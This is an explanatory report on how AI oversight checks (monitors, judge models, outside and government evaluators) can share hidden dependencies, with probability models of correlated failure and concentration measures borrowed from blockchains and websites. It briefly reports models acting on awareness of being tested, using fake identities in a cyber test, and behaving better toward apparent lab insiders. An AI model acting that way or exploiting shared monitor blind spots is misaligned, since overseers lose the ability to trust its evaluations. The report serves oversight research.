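# Hidden common dependencies in the AI safety and oversight ecosystem

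## What AI oversight is made of, and how its parts can share a weakness

AI oversight is the set of checks that companies, researchers and governments run on AI systems to learn what those systems can do, whether they behave as intended and whether their safeguards hold. Developers run some checks before they release a model, software runs others while people use it, and outside organisations run still others. With several checks, one should catch an error that another misses. But several checks may give little more protection than one if they all depend on the same thing, such as the same underlying model, the same funder or the same company's permission to test. Such a dependency is hidden when people outside the arrangement have no way to see it.

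### The layers of oversight

Oversight starts with the company that builds the model. The company tests the model and publishes the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers the model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, do AI research and attack computer systems, along with its response to harmful requests. Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and released it with biological safeguards it had already applied to earlier models. At this layer, the same company chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and decides how to respond.

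Software does part of the checking. A monitor is an automated system that watches another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, while a judge model is a language model that grades another model's output. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers classifiers that block actions and automated after-the-fact monitoring of the company's internal use of its models. It also has a section on Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a judge model was used in tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each test transcript, and the judge then gives a score from 1 to 10 for signs that the model believed it was being tested and acted on that belief. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts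 a 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Outside evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test its models or practices. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model through its API and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems.

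Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute examines models before release, but only when developers let it. In July it found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The company gave no reason and did not link the decision to the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). A draft federal bill of June 2026 would make the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main licensor of private organisations that assess the most capable models for catastrophic risk.

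Those private organisations make up the newest layer, and most of it does not exist yet. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the American laws behind it. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent third-party audits from 2028. California has created an official designation for "independent verification organizations", bodies that would assess AI systems against set criteria, but does not require developers to hire one. Connecticut has started a pilot for up to five such bodies.

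### Common dependencies and two senses of independence

A common dependency is anything that two or more checks rely on, so that its failure affects them together. For example, METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access. If Anthropic had computed some of the scores wrongly, the error could have affected both the company's conclusions and METR's, unless METR's own tests happened to expose it. METR disclosed all this, so the dependency is not hidden.

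A single point of failure is a component or organisation whose failure alone defeats a whole set of checks. Many common dependencies are not single points of failure. If three of five checks run on one cloud host, for example, the other two still work when that host fails. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

Two checks have nominal independence when they come from different organisations, with different staff and different reports. They have effective independence when the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the difference with ten safety techniques, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion.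 If the techniques always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with only one of them. A single technique with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing would be safer. Dung and Mai were writing about methods of making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to organisations that test those systems. Real checks will lie somewhere between the two extremes.

### Outages, blind spots and pressure

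A shared dependency can do harm when it stops working. If several monitors send their queries to one model provider, an outage at that provider stops them all at once. An outage is usually the easiest of these harms to establish because it leaves dated logs and status notices, and a list of each monitor's suppliers shows in advance which monitors would be affected. The remedy is spare capacity with a different supplier and a rule for what the watched system must do while unmonitored. The rule matters because a monitor that has stopped can look the same from outside as one with nothing to report.

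When checks share a blind spot, they all keep running but are wrong in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) analyses one generative model that writes software, defends it and tests it. Some flaws are of a kind the model handles badly, so it introduces them when writing the software, overlooks them when defending it and never tests for them. The result is false agreement, in which the checkers accept the same false claim without raising an alarm, which looks like confirmation to an outsider.

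Buying from different suppliers may not prevent a shared blind spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models can come to process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities. The blind spot can also come from the model under test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the person asking. The models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI labs, though the effects were small on average. Still, any evaluator whom a model takes for an insider may see somewhat better behaviour than the public does. A second evaluator whom the model also takes for an insider would see the same improvement and appear to confirm the first evaluator's result.

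Finding out whether checkers share a blind spot takes an experiment, because supplier lists and contracts cannot show it. All the checkers review the same material, which contains known faults, and the experimenter counts how often they miss the same ones. Real variety in models, methods and people helps reduce shared blind spots.

By putting pressure on people and institutions, one party can influence many checks without any of them breaking down. Developers hold most of the information that an evaluation requires, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that this lets them largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Governments can also exert such influence. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold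 new models back from the UK institute until the United States had reviewed them. That single request concerned the institute's access to both companies. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relays a Telegraph story, reports that the administration later reversed the request. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British AI minister said the institute would keep its pre-release access. It is unclear whether the American request had anything to do with the omission of Mythos 5.1.

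An AI company can influence its evaluators without giving them orders. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the hope of access to the next model can shape an evaluation of the current one, and gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will end the invitations. Friendship with a company's employees may also influence evaluators. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has addressed part of this worry by promising that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, though it would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material.

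Pressure is the hardest of these harms to prove, because a mild report may mean that the model did well. Evidence can come from contracts, funding records, drafts before and after the company's edits, and records of what evaluators published and whether they kept access afterward. The legal and financial remedies are a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill, funding that does not come from the company under test, and evaluators' control over publication. These remedies would not fix a blind spot, and switching evaluators to unrelated judge models would not make them less exposed to a company that decides whom to invite back.

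### Five evaluators, invented for illustration

Suppose a company cites five outside evaluators that tested its new model and found no serious problem. They have different names, offices and directors. Four use the same judge model, J, to grade the new model's outputs. Three have the same main funder, F. All five depend on the company for access to the model.

| Evaluator | Who grades the outputs | Main funder | Who grants access |
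|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Judge model J | A university | The company |
| Birch | Judge model J | Its own endowment | The company |
| Cedar | Judge model J | F | The company |
| Elm | Judge model J | F | The company |
| Hazel | Human graders | F | The company |

The company's permission is a single point of failure, because one refusal removes all five evaluators. If J cannot detect a kind of deception, four evaluators will miss it and only Hazel has a chance of catching it. If F withdraws its grants, Alder and Birch can continue.

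If both things happen, Hazel has no money and the evaluators that still operate rely on a judge that cannot detect the fault, so nobody is left to find it. If F had funded Alder, Birch and Cedar instead, Hazel would have survived, even though four evaluators would still have shared a judge and three would still have shared a funder. An outsider therefore needs to know which evaluators share each supplier, not just how many.

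How many evaluators the company effectively has also depends on what might go wrong. It has five if the worry is a careless mistake by one team, two if the worry is a flaw in J, and one if the worry is a refusal of access.

### Why such dependencies stay hidden

Confidential contracts are the most direct reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who share non-public information with evaluators usually do so under individually negotiated agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. It adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. An outsider may therefore learn that an evaluation took place but not what the evaluator had agreed to leave out.

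Other dependencies stay hidden because nobody names the supplier. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic cites "external testing" that agreed with its own view of the model's research ability, but does not name the tester. Readers therefore cannot check whether the tester relied on the company's data or shared a funder with another evaluator. Funders' own interests can also be hidden. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independent evaluation called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman criticises it for leaving room for donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

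An organisation can also depend on its suppliers' suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of ties between AI organisations, and one entry in its dataset records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A client of IBM may thus depend on OpenAI without having signed anything with it. An evaluator that buys a grading tool could be in the same position, and might not know. Even publicly reported ties are often thinly documented. About 80% of the relationships in the dataset, counted month by month, each appear in only one document.

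Some organisations publish funding details that others keep private. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 6% of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Disclosure lets others judge this dependency but does not remove it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for similar openness about what access evaluators have and the terms of their work.

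### Evidence in pieces

No published study appears to map the whole of AI oversight. The dataset from Cen and colleagues comes closest, covering about 9,700 organisations drawn from more than 13,000 documents. It has a category for evaluation relationships, but they built it by starting from 36 model makers and searching for partnerships, investments, acquisitions and similar deals. Its coverage is densest around the large developers, and it doesn't include private agreements.

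The dataset is also an example of the problem it could help to study. One OpenAI model extracts the relationships from each document in two passes, which Cen and colleagues call independent, but both passes may well overlook the same things. The team checked 50 random entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check the sources for four of the others, and the remaining entry gave the wrong status. This is good evidence that the entries are mostly accurate, but the check could not detect relationships the model missed, because it covered only those the model had extracted.

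*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how developers, consumers, funders, media, a regulator and an evaluator react to one another. The model has only one evaluator, so it cannot be used to study what happens when several evaluators share a weakness.

The remaining evidence is of several kinds, and each has a gap. Experiments can show that two models miss the same faults, but not that working evaluators use those models. System cards and risk reports describe internal tests and monitors only in as much detail as the developer chooses. Evaluators' own notes record access and editing rights for one assessment at a time. Funding and staff records show who could apply pressure, but cannot by themselves prove that anyone did. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses such records to trace ties among the Forum's members. News reports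 cover some of the cases in which a company or government blocks access. Incident reports come closest to direct proof of a common-cause failure, but only after one has happened and somebody has noticed it.

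## Why several checks can miss the same thing: the mathematics

Real checks lie somewhere between Dung and Mai's two extremes, depending on how often each check fails and how often the checks fail on the same cases. We can use basic probability theory to combine these two quantities into the chance that every check misses the same fault.

### Two checkers

Suppose two checkers examine the same faulty items, such as false claims or unsafe actions. The first misses a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. When both miss the same item, the result is false agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculates how often this happens.

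Give each checker a score E for every item: 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average of E₁ is p₁, and the average of E₂ is p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both checkers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the scores, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = P(both miss) − p₁p₂

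Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both scores gives the error correlation, ρ. A score that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors, and it is zero when ρ is zero.

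The two error rates also limit the overlap, whatever its cause. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two checkers cannot both miss more faults than the better one misses. They are certain to miss some of the same faults only when their miss rates add up to more than 100%. If each misses 60% of faults, for example, at least 20% of all faults must be missed by both.

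Suppose one checker misses 10% of faults and another misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of faults get past both. At the upper bound, 5% get past both, which is ten times as many with no change in either checker's accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.28 between linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. At that value, about 2.3% of faults get past both checkers, and the weaker checker catches only 53% of the faults the better one misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

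A correlation of 0.28 is higher than it may look, because the maximum for these two checkers is about 0.69, not 1. One misses twice as many items as the other, so they cannot fail on exactly the same ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ as a share of the maximum that the error rates allow.

Replacing a checker with one less similar to the other checker can raise the joint miss rate if the replacement is less accurate. Suppose we replace the checker that misses 5% of faults with one that misses 15%, and ρ falls from 0.28 to 0.10. The joint miss rate then rises slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%.

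### Better checkers, larger effect

Correlation matters more as checkers improve. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate checkers with ρ fixed at 0.28.

| Each checker misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at ρ = 0.28 | Increase | Second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 14.9% | 1.7 times | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.5% | 3.5 times | 35% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 29 times | 29% |
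| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.028% | 281 times | 28% |

At a 30% error rate, correlation adds 5.9 percentage points to the joint miss rate, less than the 9 points expected if errors were independent. The two contributions are equal at an error rate of about 22%, and below that correlation contributes more. At a 1% error rate, correlation makes the joint miss rate almost thirty times what it would be with independent errors.

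The last column shows why. If the first checker has missed a fault, the chance that the second also misses it is p + ρ(1−p). As p shrinks, this chance falls towards ρ but never below it, so even a very accurate second checker misses about 28% of the faults that get past the first. An analyst who multiplies the two error rates therefore makes the largest relative mistake with the most accurate checkers.

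The table holds ρ constant, so it may understate how often accurate checkers err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average ρ of 0.56 among three leading judge models that each erred on only 7–9% of items.

### Larger panels

For panels of checkers, researchers often report an effective number of votes, using a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose n checkers have errors of equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (n−1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is only as precise as a smaller panel of independent checkers, whose size is

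effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.28, five checkers are worth about 2.4 independent ones, and ten are worth about 2.8. A panel of any size is worth less than 1/ρ, which is about 3.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judge models with an average correlation of 0.39 and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

The figure is easy to over-interpret. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it compares the variances of the raw average errors only if all the checkers' errors have the same variance. Hossain and colleagues add that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. They also found that an average correlation can hide the pattern of errors. When a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

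The effective number also concerns averages, whereas many safeguards work if any one checker raises an alarm. These safeguards fail only when every checker misses the fault, and correlations between pairs do not determine how often that happens. For example, if three checkers each miss 10% of faults and every pair jointly misses 2.6%, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 2.6%.

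Reliability engineers have a more direct way to calculate the failure of a whole group. The nuclear industry led this work, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date its first guideline to 1975. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike every unit at once. The rest are the unit's own. If each of n units fails with probability p, the chance that all fail is approximately

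P(all fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

If three checkers each missed 10% of faults independently, 0.1% of faults would get past all three. With β at 0.2, a fifth of each checker's misses come from shared causes, so 2% of faults get past all three for that reason. Each checker also misses 8% of faults for its own reasons, and about 0.05% of faults get past all three this way by chance. The total is about 2%, or twenty times the independent figure. A fourth checker would barely reduce it, because the 2% from shared causes would remain. Halving either β or every checker's error rate would reduce the total to about 1%.

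The beta-factor model is too simple for some cases because it assumes that a shared cause affects every unit or none. It cannot represent the invented example of five evaluators, in which a flaw in judge model J affects every evaluator except Hazel. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that plant operators have generally replaced the beta-factor model with one that allows for partial failures. The NRC's own analysts use the alpha-factor model, which records what fraction of failure events affect exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on.

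The difference can be large. Suppose again that three checkers each miss 10% of faults, and that a fifth of those misses come from shared causes. If each shared cause affects only two checkers, then by the handbook's formula about 0.3% of faults get past all three, compared with 2% when each shared cause affects all three.

### Why separate teams fail together

Neither ρ nor β explains why checkers that have had no contact would make the same mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers an answer for the case of N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The high reliability expected of this method depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

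Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for one specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on input x, so that θ measures how hard the input is. A program drawn at random fails on x with probability θ(x). Two programs drawn separately both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

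The first term on the right is the independent rate. The second is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally hard. Any variation in their difficulty makes joint failures more common than independence would predict, even if the teams work in complete isolation.

The same reasoning applies to checkers looking for faults. Suppose 80% of faults are easy and each of two checkers misses 2.5% of those, while 20% are hard and each checker misses 40%. Within each group, the checkers err independently. Each checker misses 10% of all faults, and both miss the same 3.25%, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all faults. This corresponds to a ρ of 0.25. Checkers can therefore miss the same hard cases even when they have no supplier in common.

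If two checkers use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the equation. This covariance can be negative when faults that are hard for one method are easy for the other. If it is negative, the joint miss rate is lower than it would be if the checkers missed faults independently. This is the mathematical case for choosing checkers that have difficulty with different faults, rather than just checkers from different organisations.

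Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much assuming independence would overstate the benefit of using several programs. They had no measurements of θ, so they chose a distribution they thought plausible, in which a single program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Taking a majority vote of five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, whereas the independence model predicted a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs took seventeen programs, instead of the five predicted by the independence model.

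Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less reliable. If 60% of possible programs fail on certain inputs, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that majority voting is better on average than a single program if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. When a single alarm is enough to flag a fault, rather than a majority vote, an extra checker cannot increase missed faults, although it may increase false alarms.

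### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every version.

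Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. The excess was about a hundred standard deviations. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

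Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point in the middle. Common failures always involved versions from both universities, so attending the same university could not explain them. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

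The result angered some advocates of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students. This account of the dispute relies mostly on one side's paper, Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length. The critics objected that the problem was small, the testing weak and the programming process casual. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

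Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined this pattern further. Knight and Leveson added that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The specification in UCLA's six-version study was so detailed that it left programmers little room to differ.

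A later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, weakens the objection about method. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development process close to the one the critics favoured. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent. The critics' objection to using students is harder to dismiss, because all these experiments did so.

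Neither side's evidence shows that redundancy is worthless. In the 1986 experiment, an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, voting by majority, failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on about 1 in a million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They made 69 attempts with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

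Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That average overstates the benefit of voting, because one program produced more than half of all the individual failures and voting usually overruled it. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 inputs.

### Finding ρ and β for real oversight

The formulas give a joint failure rate once ρ or β is known, but those values have to be measured for the monitors and evaluators that now check AI systems. Estimating ρ requires giving the checkers items with known faults and counting the joint misses, while estimating β requires recording real failures and sorting them by cause. The 0.28 and 0.2 in the examples above therefore do not describe any oversight arrangement in use.

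The US nuclear regulator's database held 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, which laboratory staff had identified from operators' reports. There appears to be no comparable public record for AI oversight, and numbers from another industry would not be a substitute. Even within nuclear power, the NRC now tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when they model failures across reactor units, after its preliminary review found that only about 10% of the events involved similar equipment in different units.

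Correlation between checkers' errors is also hardest to measure when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss 1% of faults and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.28, they jointly miss 0.29%. An experimenter testing them on 100 known faults would see no joint miss about three times in four, and might wrongly conclude that their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli similarly argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions of software fail independently at the very low failure rates needed when a failure could kill people.

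A measured ρ also depends on the mix of items in the test. In the earlier example with easy and hard faults, ρ was 0.25 and 3.25% of faults got past both checkers together. If every fault were hard, ρ would fall to zero, because the checkers err independently within that group, but 16% of faults would get past both. An attacker who learns which faults are hard can cause this change deliberately.

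## How concealed concentration is measured in other networks

Researchers need an experiment to learn how often checkers fail together, but they can use records to find out what the checkers rely on. They have gathered such records for blockchains, websites and privacy apps, where many separate parties seem to share a task but a few companies may control it. Much of their method applies to AI oversight, though their best-known measure does not.

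### From a list of names to a dependency graph

The investigator starts by choosing the function that must survive. For a website, that might be loading pages for visitors. For a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement, it might be accepting new transactions. The choice matters because a system can be spread out in one respect and concentrated in another. Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022) divide a blockchain into eight layers, from hardware to geography. For each layer, they ask what the key resource is, who controls it and what could go wrong if too few parties controlled it.

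The next step is to list the parties that appear to provide the function and trace each one to its owner and suppliers. The investigator can then draw a dependency graph, with arrows from each party, owner and supplier to whatever it relies on. The graph has to distinguish suppliers that a party cannot do without from those it could replace at once. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (Brown, 2023) gives less weight to outside services that assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, because Ethereum's own participants can do this if those services fail.

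The investigator then computes concentration at every layer: among the parties, their owners, their hosts and the makers of their software. Finally, the investigator removes points from the graph, one at a time and then in combination, to test whether the network still performs its function.

Suppose ten companies each handle a tenth of a payment network's transactions. Seven of them rent servers from the same host, while the other three each use a different host. Removing the shared host stops 70% of the transactions, but someone looking only at the list of companies would conclude that no single failure could stop more than 10%.

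### Four measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all parties:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is close to zero when there are many small parties and equals 1 for a monopoly. The ten companies have an HHI of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. Their hosts have an HHI of 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Some economists and regulators square percentages instead, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000 and these hosts a score of 5,200.

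The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together control more than a threshold share of a system, usually half. Five of the ten companies control exactly half of the payment network, so the coefficient for the companies is 6. At the host layer it is 1. The threshold should reflect how the system fails. If the payment network stopped whenever it lost more than a third of its capacity, the threshold would be a third and the coefficient for the companies would be 4.

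Shannon entropy comes from information theory. It rises when there are more parties and when their shares are more even:

H = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + … + sₙ log₂ sₙ)

Zhang, Ma and Liu (2022), in another *SoK*, calculate 2^H to convert the entropy H into the number of equal-sized parties that would have the same entropy. The result is 10 for the companies and about 2.6 for their hosts.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to study income and wealth, measures inequality. With xᵢ as the holding of party i and x̄ as the average holding, it is

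G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄)

| Measure | The ten companies | Their hosts | If all ten shared one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Shannon entropy | 3.32 bits | 1.36 bits | 0 bits |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient is zero for both ten equal companies and a single host, because neither case involves inequality. If the last three companies moved to the dominant host, the coefficient would fall from 0.45 to 0, even though the danger would then be greatest. Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, therefore advise against using it to measure decentralisation. They prefer entropy for general comparisons and the Nakamoto coefficient for systems with an actual threshold of control.

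### Blockchains

In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions. Anyone with most of the computing power could reverse recent payments or keep other people's payments out. When Ovezik and colleagues examined the network in 2022, it had miners in 95 countries. However, many miners join pools, whose leaders choose the transactions, and four pools controlled more than 75% of the computing power, so the largest three must have had more than half. Four manufacturers dominated the market for mining machines, and 99.15% of full nodes, the computers that check every transaction, ran the same program, Bitcoin Core. There was no data on some parts of the system, including which wallet programs people used to hold their bitcoins.

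Ovezik and colleagues also propose a minimum test. A blockchain system fails it if one legal person, such as a company, controls enough of any layer to break something the system is supposed to guarantee. Tether and USDC, digital tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for dollars, fail because a single company issues and redeems each of them.

The American defence research agency DARPA paid the security firm Trail of Bits to look for concentration that blockchain designers had not intended. The resulting report, *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022), shows why an investigator should trace owners before counting participants. Some blockchains rely on validators, which deposit tokens and vote in proportion to their deposits. Most of these blockchains stop if validators with a third of the deposits misbehave. In August 2021 Ethereum's validator-based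 chain had up to 219,182 validators, but four depositors running 12 nodes held more than a third of the deposits. On another blockchain, BSC, seven validators were needed to reach a third, but the cryptocurrency exchange Binance controlled three of them. The Nakamoto coefficient, which is the number of separate parties needed to reach that threshold, was therefore five.

Sultanik and colleagues also found that about 60% of Bitcoin traffic passed through three internet providers. Because the traffic was unencrypted, a provider could have read messages and chosen to drop them. About 21% of Bitcoin nodes ran an old version of Bitcoin Core with known vulnerabilities. To compare the programs behind ten cryptocurrencies, the team listed the software components that each program relied on and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Three programs that separate teams had developed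 independently of Bitcoin's program still scored 0.90 to 0.95 when compared with it, which shows that they relied on largely the same components. The scores don't show which shared component would do harm if it failed.

For a removal test, the team took each country out of a model of the Bitcoin network in turn and measured how much influence shifted among the remaining countries and how much harder it became for them to reach the miners. They also found that a weakness in one layer can change the threshold for an attack in another. When messages travel slowly, miners waste effort on out-of-date blocks, so an attacker needs less computing power to overtake them. At normal speeds an attacker needed about 49% of the total, and a delay of a few minutes would have reduced that to 40%.

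*Decentralization* is a survey of people who run blockchain nodes, mostly in the Cosmos family of blockchains. Lynham and Goodell (2025) collected 35 responses, 14 partial, and interviewed seven operators. Asked what "decentralization theatre" meant, one respondent described a chain with a high Nakamoto coefficient where 70% of the voting power ran on the same hosting provider. This was an illustration, not a measurement of a real chain, but it has the same structure as the payment network above. Cosmos chains need two-thirds of the voting power to agree on each block, so an outage at that provider would stop the chain.

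One interviewee recalled data-centre outages that stopped some chains because too many of their validators were in the same place. The interviewee could not remember whether the German host Hetzner was involved, but said that it was so cheap and reliable that, on economic grounds alone, everyone should be using it. If many operators make that sensible choice, a single outage can affect them all.

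Operators also described depending on a blockchain's own foundation or development team, which a map of servers would not show. About 76% said that support from the foundation or team usually or always decided whether running a validator was profitable. One interviewee said that validators were afraid to make a decision that would anger the team. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

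A shared security weakness can be as damaging as a shared host. In March 2022, attackers stole more than $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain used mainly for games. According to Ju and colleagues, the attackers had taken over five validators, a majority, through a single vulnerability.

### Websites

In 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, a domain name system (DNS) provider, with traffic. DNS turns a website's name into the numerical address of its server. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unreachable for a few hours. Pinterest also went down, because it used Fastly, a content delivery network (CDN) that stores copies of web pages close to users, and Fastly used Dyn.

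In *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020) studied how commonly the 100,000 most popular websites depended on third parties for DNS, CDNs and certificate authorities. Certificate authorities vouch for a site's identity and tell browsers whether its certificate is still valid. According to their slides, the Dyn attack affected 178,000 domains.

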